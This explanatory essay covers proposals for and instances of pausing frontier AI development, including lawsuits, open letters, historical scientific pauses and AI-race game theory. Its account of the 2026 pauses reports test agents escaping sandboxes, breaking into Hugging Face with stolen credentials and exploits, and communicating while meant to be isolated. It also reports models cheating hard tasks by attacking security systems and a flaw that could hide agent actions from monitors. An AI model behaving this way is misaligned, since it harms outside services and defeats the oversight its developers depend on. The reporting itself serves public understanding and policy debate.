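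Some opponents of the companies have gone to court instead. The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit asked a federal court to freeze development of OpenAI's products until, among other things, an independent council could approve each use in advance, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. They withdrew the suit a few months later. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

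The broadest case began on 12 November, when the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits say the companies knowingly built systems they cannot control, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They want the court to immediately bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). This court-ordered pause is meant to last until safety measures catch up.

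The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. The companies can reply that the state already regulates frontier models through SB 53, which lets them proceed if they make the required disclosures. Judges are also often reluctant to take over a regulator's job.

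An order would also be hard to supervise. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran with software that preserved its reasoning. If OpenAI improved that software without changing the model, the judge would have to decide whether the result was a more capable system.

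## Pauses: what stops, for how long and what ends them

Anyone who calls for a pause has to decide what should stop, who should stop it, for how long, and what has to happen before it resumes. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco are clear about what should stop and who should stop it, but they want the order to last until safety measures catch up, so a judge would have to decide when that had happened. Campaigners, governments and AI companies have all had trouble deciding when a pause should end.

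### The six-month letter

The best-known call for a pause in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. By early May, 27,565 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Yampolskiy and Häggström.

The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could keep selling their existing models, train smaller ones and do most other research. The institute suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so a rival lab could not be sure whether the pause would cover a large training run it was planning.

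The signatories wanted the pause to include all the important developers and to be "public and verifiable", though they did not explain how anyone would check. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter sets no deadline for this and does not name a government.

The least clear part of the proposal is how the pause would end. It would last at least six months, during which labs and independent experts would write safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not say whether training could resume if the protocols were still unfinished in September. In a footnote, they support this standard by citing an international principle that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", but that principle is much easier to satisfy. For example, a careful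 driver poses no unreasonable risk, even though nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that she will never hit anyone.

The signatories also quoted OpenAI to support their call for a pause. In February 2023, OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computation. The signatories replied, "That point is now." But OpenAI had described review before training and limits on the growth of computation, neither of which requires every lab to stop. The signatories could fairly answer that no reviewer existed yet and that a pause would give people time to create one.

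No major lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. In May 2023, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter's date, and he announced it in July.

According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman complained that the signatories had missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it could have observed a pause for a while without changing its plans. Later events support his complaint. In 2024, OpenAI made its models much better at mathematics by training them to reason at length before answering, apparently without a much larger pretraining run. A pause based on the size of pretraining runs would not have covered that training.

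Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the social effects of AI, objected that the letter ignored the harm AI was already doing and concentrated on hypothetical threats, as The Indian Express summarises it. The signatories had cited a paper by Gebru, Bender and others as evidence that AI was dangerous. The three researchers were worried about exploited workers, companies that took people's data without permission, and a flood of machine-made text and images. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and label synthetic content.

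A pause would have done little about this, because GPT-4 would have stayed on sale. That is a good reason not to rely on a pause alone, but it does not show that a pause would have been wrong. The signatories had also asked for watermarks, audits and liability for harm. But legislators have limited time, and those who spend a year on the risk of extinction may never address data workers' pay.

Italy showed that spring how a stop aimed at a present harm could work. At the end of March, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The authority then published a list of changes it wanted, and OpenAI made enough of them to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April. The stop ended within a month because the list was specific and one authority could check it.

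Other critics objected to the timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Dario Amodei thought a pause in 2023 was too early because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have come when safety researchers could learn least from it. It might still have given governments time to hire experts and write laws, which did not require more capable models.

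### Consensus as an exit condition

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence sets no end date for the prohibition it proposes. The prohibition would cover everyone and would end only when there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a former minister, wants the British government to lead the search for an international agreement. He points to Britain's part in negotiating the treaties on chemical weapons and land mines.

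The statement does not name anyone to certify either condition. An international panel like the one that reports on climate change could judge whether scientists agree, but it would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If consensus means that nine researchers in ten consider the work safe, many would have to change their minds.

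Scientists would need evidence to meet the condition for lifting the prohibition, and the prohibition might prevent them from getting it. Collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider had already happened in nature, which gave scientists evidence about the collider's safety, but nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. Scientists could learn a lot from systems just below the prohibited level, so the condition is easier to meet if the prohibition allows work on them. But allowing that work makes it more likely that someone will exceed the limit by accident.

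Public buy-in is easier to measure, but "strong" could mean 60 per cent in an opinion poll or a two-thirds majority in a referendum in every country. A government that wanted to resume development could choose the definition that was easiest to meet.

Biologists have tried a very similar pair of conditions. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared it irresponsible to create genetically edited babies until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. Neither condition had been met by November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Most scientists in the field still oppose making such babies, so the restriction has lasted more than a decade with one well-known violation. However, his experiment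 needed only a small team and willing couples. It directly endangered only a few people, whereas one violation of a prohibition on superintelligence could endanger everyone.

### A brake that nobody has built

In July 2026, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Inc. Russia, they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the employees.

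The employees asked for a mechanism for pausing, but did not ask anyone to stop yet. Once it existed, somebody would still have to decide what should stop, who should stop it, and when the pause should start and end. This makes the letter much easier to sign than the one from 2023. The request is still sensible, because governments that had to negotiate a pause from scratch during an emergency would probably finish too late.

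One candidate to run the mechanism is an international organisation that OpenAI proposed in June, which does not exist. It could coordinate a slowdown when safety work was falling behind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Altman has said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that would not let the largest developers shut out competitors or look like collusion between them.

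In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads the model's written reasoning to look for bad intentions. Engineers could test a new monitor on models deliberately trained to misbehave, so this condition would be easier to certify than scientific consensus.

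Pachocki would set the level partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4's log-perplexity was about 0.91 on text from OpenAI's internal code. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more dramatic abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options, and a model at 0.69 would be choosing between about two.

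Pachocki acknowledges that developers test their models on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. He also acknowledges that models become more capable when they reason for longer, which does not lower their perplexity. A company could therefore obey the limit and keep improving its products. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

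### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists carried out the most successful pause of this kind. By 1973, they could cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into human gut bacteria. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues pointed out that the bacteria might escape and spread, so he put the experiment off.

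In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They asked only for caution when inserting other animal DNA. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the dangers better or found adequate ways to prevent the new molecules from spreading.

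Scientists could work towards the condition for ending the pause. About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments under safety measures matched to the estimated risk. For riskier work, they wanted weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which researchers still had to develop. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. As far as anyone knows, scientists obeyed the pause, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that followed. The NIH later relaxed many of the rules.

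Chehadé (2024) concludes in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* that AI scientists should write the rules for AI too. But when biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, few laboratories could do them, and most of those laboratories depended on public money. Nobody was selling a product made with the technique, and biologists had plenty of other work to do during the pause. By contrast, most of the scientists who understand frontier AI best work for companies that sell it, and many own shares in those companies.

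The arrangement became less effective once there was money to be made. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, and Genentech, founded in April 1976, wanted to use the technique to make insulin. In 1977, scientists at the University of California in San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. A worse failure was that the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a biological weapons programme. Its scientists later engineered dangerous bacteria to resist antibiotics, one of the things Berg's group had asked people not to do.

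### Gain-of-function research

The 2023 letter listed gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused. In this research, scientists change a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, to learn how a pandemic might start. By 2011, two teams had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, government laboratories in the United States mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

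On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It asked scientists who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause had no fixed length and was to end when the government had adopted a new policy, after advice from a national biosecurity board and a study of risks and benefits. The government lifted the pause more than three years later, on 19 December 2017, and replaced it with a review process in which a panel would examine risky proposals before the NIH could fund them.

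The White House could do this quickly, without a new law or the scientists' consent, because it was paying for the research. No government has this power over a company that pays for its own training runs.

The pause had exceptions from the beginning. It stopped 21 projects at first, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. Some involved MERS, and scientists badly needed laboratory animals to test treatments for it. There were good reasons for these exceptions, but each one required an official to judge how dangerous an experiment might be.

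In 2016, in one such judgement that became notorious, the NIH let a nonprofit called EcoHealth Alliance continue a project in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Officials did not expect the combinations to be more dangerous to people, so they decided that the pause did not apply. They told EcoHealth to stop if any of the new viruses grew much better than the original. The NIH said in 2021 that mice infected with one of them had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. But a rule that depends on an experiment's expected result can easily fail when the result is a surprise. A pause on models "more powerful than GPT-4" has the same problem unless it uses a proxy such as computation.

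The review panel that replaced the pause examined only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The AI company pauses of 2026 began after a test went wrong. In July, OpenAI was running models in a sandbox on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful research prototype. Some escaped to the internet and used stolen login details and a chain of software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, according to Inc. Russia. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, Fortune (2026) reported.

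Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each project before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Astra, a model still in development, had played no part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra either.

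Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems because an outside tester had accidentally left the internet connected. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in both cases the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their full abilities.

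| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during outside tests | Hacking tests by outsiders on unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks; some training was still on hold on 31 August | Lower-risk training |
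| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests in which agents tried to break out |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

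All four pauses were narrow. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic's summer pause as a halt to some training of unreleased models. More exactly, Anthropic stopped using certain reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Each pause affected work that the company wanted to do, but none resembled the six-month halt to larger models that people had asked for in 2023.

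### Who decided that it was safe to resume

Before work could resume, OpenAI required engineers to isolate the models better and install monitors that would raise an alarm within about 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alarms, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

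OpenAI also had evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. Its engineers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But OpenAI built the test around an incident it already knew about, and Astra's good behaviour did not guarantee that its successor would behave well. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

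When OpenAI paused training again in September, it had teams of agents try to escape from their sandboxes. The agents found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet, and engineers then closed off those routes, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The pause produced useful repairs in only 11 days. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected safeguards in use. The two nonprofits had not verified this by late October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

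Anthropic had tried a pause with a clear exit condition before any of these incidents. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing environments faster than anyone could check them. It found faults in more than 10 per cent, and each faulty environment had to be fixed before it could be used in training again. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back. These conditions worked because each applied to one fault or one team at a time. Even so, Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use.

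The condition for ending Anthropic's current delay is much looser, because the company only has to be satisfied with its own progress on safety and security. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. That number does not show how many of the issues were serious or how many others remain.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training begins. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since the company had told investors about a delay in October and could face legal trouble if that were false. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post's claim that nobody else can check is probably too strong, because METR's embedded staff may be able to see when pretraining starts.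 But METR cannot decide whether the safety work is good enough for training to begin.

The blogger makes a similar objection to the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on future models. Safety and security work is exempt, but Anthropic decides what qualifies, and the same research can also make models more capable. A legal waiting period would need a definition of exempt work that did not depend on the company's judgement.

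According to WPXI, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. If he would, his main objection is about who a pause would bind, and a good enough treaty could answer it. If not, his objection rests mainly on his belief that AI is very valuable and can be built safely.

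### What happens on the day a pause ends

A pause might lead to faster and more dangerous progress when it ends. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which is roughly the recent trend, and companies keep buying chips while the pause lasts. When it ends, they can immediately start runs as large as they would have reached without it. If *g* is the yearly growth and *T* is the length of the pause in years, the largest run jumps by a factor of

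*g*^*T*

If computation grows fivefold each year, a six-month pause would lead to a jump of about 2.2 times (the square root of five), a one-year pause to a jump of five times and a two-year pause to a jump of 25 times. Anthropic's six-week delay would lead to a jump of only about 1.2 times. Better algorithms could add to these jumps. If researchers also learned to get the same results with a third as much computation each year, the effective jump after six months would be about 3.9 times.

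In a September 2023 essay called *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued that researchers learn to align AI by building models, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She argued that a pause would interrupt this process while hardware and algorithms kept improving. After the pause, developers would move quickly through several levels of ability, with less chance to learn from each one. She also expected a pause to push research towards countries that cared less about safety.

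Developers have made far larger jumps without any pause. GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, and on a logarithmic scale a factor of 2.2 is about a fifth of that increase. A six-month pause would therefore skip little that researchers could have studied. The objection is much more serious for a pause of several years, which the Sanders–Casar halt could become if Congress were slow to staff the new department.

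Even then, companies would probably buy fewer chips. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect better models to bring in more money, and investors would provide less if nobody could train such models. But chips also run existing models for customers. If demand for those models kept growing, companies would continue to build data centres, and much of the hardware could be used for training later. The ten-year pause that researchers proposed in October would avoid this by replacing that hardware with chips that are impractical for training.

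In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had quickly caught up with their earlier trend after an interruption, and found no clear example. This is some evidence against Belrose. However, AI may be unusual because its most important input, computer chips, can be stockpiled during a pause.

Alignment research can also continue during a pause. Under the 2023 letter, researchers could have kept studying GPT-4, and in 2026 OpenAI used smaller runs to examine its models' behaviour while the largest run was on hold. Belrose is right that some problems appear only in more capable models, so researchers would eventually learn less from the existing ones. They would probably still have more to learn after six months, given how long GPT-4 kept surprising its users.

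A regulator could also prevent the jump by limiting growth when the pause ends. If each new run could be at most 1.5 times as large as the biggest one three months earlier, computation would grow about fivefold a year, as it did before the pause. Developers would pass through the same stages six months later than they would have without a pause, and researchers could study each one. But companies would then have chips they were not allowed to use fully, which would give each a strong reason to ask for an exception.

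## The objection that competitors would not comply

A company that had to leave chips unused after a pause would have an obvious complaint: a rival in another country might be using all of its own. People have raised this objection to almost every proposal for reviewing or restraining AGI. It makes three claims:

1. Rivals will build AGI anyway.
2. If careful developers hold back, less careful ones will take the lead.
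3. Restraint therefore makes the world less safe.

Even if the first claim is true, the second could be false, because a developer with a year's lead can stop for a month and still be ahead. The third could be false even if the first two are true, because a less careful developer with nobody close behind it might take more care than it would in a tight race.

National law addresses part of the objection. An American statute could stop Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day, so none of them would fall behind the others. But it could not stop a developer in China, and most versions of the objection are about foreign countries.

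### From McGinnis to Amodei

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that regulating AI research would mean "empowering the worst nations on earth", because military technology depends so heavily on computing. He added that a government would struggle to stop even individuals in its own country from doing the research. The second argument is weaker now, at least for frontier models, because they require computing on a scale, such as 100,000 chips, that an individual could not hide at home.

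McGinnis also thought fears of uncontrollable machines were overblown, so he had little to weigh against the military advantage. People who think the danger is real would need to weigh it against that advantage before accepting his conclusion.

Others who took the danger more seriously still expected a race. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reported a discussion at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the military might try to prevent advanced AI. Cadets and staff agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Shulman (2011) also doubted that people would choose to slow down, since a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage.

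In his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, the economist James Miller argued that the first country with an obedient superintelligence could shut down every rival project, so a country that came second might lose its independence. Rival governments might fail to reach an agreement even if they badly wanted one and knew that haste could destroy the world. Miller compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both betrayed.

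Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal for review boards met the same objection. An early reader replied on an internet forum that barriers for researchers seemed a good way to make sure somebody else got the technology first, and asked who would check that the board was trustworthy.

In November 2026, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the race objection. Unlike McGinnis, who also called restraint "infeasible", Amodei thinks some restraint is possible despite competition. He supports pacing, and he wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to help preserve the lead that a slowdown would use up.

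He also thinks that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour by competing with them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field, which is a drawback of keeping the careful developer in front that the second claim leaves out.

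### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed how competition could make developers careless even if none of them was careless by nature. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

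Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it had one chance in *n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, when

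*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own choice, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

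| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every column, but it can make one less likely when skill matters much more. With *μ* = 6, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

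Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Teams without this information choose a moderate level of safety and keep to it.

The model gives the race objection less support than people might expect. Suppose the five teams in the bottom row are bitterly opposed, and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. If one team drops out, the risk falls from 60 to 50 per cent, because the remaining teams feel less pressure and are no more reckless than the one that left. The opposite conclusion requires assuming that developers differ in character, and some do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries,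 several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of those programmes could pay for a frontier training run.

The result about knowledge also seems to be an argument against outside evaluators, since a report on how fast Anthropic is advancing may frighten its rivals into hurrying. However, the teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a developer to cut corners if nothing restrains either of them, but developers who have agreed to go slowly need to see that the others are doing so.

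Experimental evidence also suggests that a close race is dangerous mainly because of its effect on the developer in second place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* is purely theoretical, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect. An idealised race leaves out regulators, reputations and lawsuits, so the effect may be weaker among real companies.

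### Two developers and a risk of disaster

A simpler game shows when Miller's prisoner's dilemma applies. Two developers each decide whether to build AGI or wait. If there is no disaster, each gets 3 when both wait and 1 when both build. A developer that builds alone gets 4, and the one left behind gets 0. If anyone builds, a disaster happens with probability *p* and leaves each developer with −6 instead. A developer that builds alone can therefore expect 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*. The other results follow in the same way:

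| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 3 | −6*p* |
| **Developer builds** | 4 − 10*p* | 1 − 7*p* |

If the rival waits, building is better only if 4 − 10*p* is more than 3, which means *p* is below 0.1. Below that level, Miller is right that each developer does better by building, whatever the other does, and that both end up with less than if both had waited.

When the risk of disaster is above 10 per cent, neither developer wants to build while the other waits, so mutual waiting is stable. Mutual building is also stable, because a developer whose rival builds gets 1 − 7*p* by building and −6*p* by waiting, and building is better unless disaster is certain. At a risk of 20 per cent, both would get 3 by waiting and −0.4 by building, yet each would build if it was sure the other would.

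The problem is then one of trust, and the game shows how much trust each developer needs. Waiting is better as long as the probability that the rival will build is below

(10*p* − 1) / (9*p*)

which is 19 per cent if *p* is 0.12, 56 per cent if *p* is 0.2 and 89 per cent if *p* is 0.5. A developer that thinks the risk is only just above the threshold will build on a slight suspicion. One that thinks the risk is 50 per cent should wait even if the rival will probably build.

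The players may also disagree about *p*, and one confident developer is then enough to start a race. Suppose one developer puts *p* at 30 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The confident developer expects 3.5 from building alone, so it builds regardless of what the worried one does. Anticipating this, the worried developer expects −1.8 if it waits and −1.1 if it builds, so it builds too, even though it believes there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

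The confident developer also does badly. By its own estimate, it gets 0.65 from the race, when it could have had 3 if both had waited. Both developers should therefore accept an enforceable agreement, even if they still disagree about the risk. If the worried developer kept to the agreement, any penalty above 0.5 would stop the confident one from breaking it. So a campaign for a treaty need not persuade every government that AGI is likely to be catastrophic.

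The game also shows that the third claim does not follow from the first two. So far *p* has been the same whoever builds, but people who make the race objection think that a careful developer's participation lowers it. Suppose that a rival will certainly build, with a 30 per cent risk of disaster if it builds alone. The second developer still gains by joining unless this raises the risk above 40 per cent. It could therefore be right, by its own reckoning, to join even if it knew that doing so made disaster more likely, but everyone else would be worse off unless its participation brought the risk below 30 per cent.

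Matthew Barnett denies that AI developers face this kind of problem. In the discussion of Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), he points out that extinction would kill the builders too, and that higher incomes and new medicines would reach people far beyond the winning laboratory. He concludes that developers go at different speeds mainly because they disagree about the facts. In the game, his argument amounts to raising the payoff for being left behind. If that payoff were 3 instead of 0, waiting would be better than building whenever the rival built.

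Barnett is probably right about medicine. He is less convincing about company shares, and much less so about military power, which is valuable because rivals lack it. As the worried and confident developers show, a disagreement about facts alone can also cause a race when falling behind is damaging.

### What the companies did

Anthropic's change to its safety policy in 2026 is evidence that competition weakens promises. Its 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

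The change makes sense for a developer that expects its rivals to build. Amodei writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, and says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if all of them adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause, because none would have a significant lead. The rule would be weakest in a close race, when the Armstrong model predicts the most danger.

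However, the change shows only what Anthropic expected of its rivals. Nobody knows how they would have reacted if it had stopped as it had promised, since it apparently never halted a frontier training run under the old policy. It has since held back more than the new policy seems to require. It postponed its next pretraining run. It also withheld its Mythos models for a time, which Amodei has said probably used up a large part of a several-month lead, as Freedom Bunker reports.

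According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it stated its conditions for a joint pause. These are the preferences of developers in the second version of the game, who would rather wait if the others do.

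Those who make such statements give up nothing while the conditions remain unlikely. If two companies each promise to stop when the other does, both can keep their word and carry on indefinitely. A more convincing offer would specify which training runs must stop and which companies must join, and would commit the speaker to act once those companies had joined. Anthropic's terms meet some of these requirements, but Hassabis's remark, as Hunt reports it, meets none of them.

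Other developers meanwhile continued to release models. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, compares Anthropic's delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models in October and November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, a Google employee had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Chinese laboratories published the weights of new flagship models almost every month. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told AI laboratories to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel.

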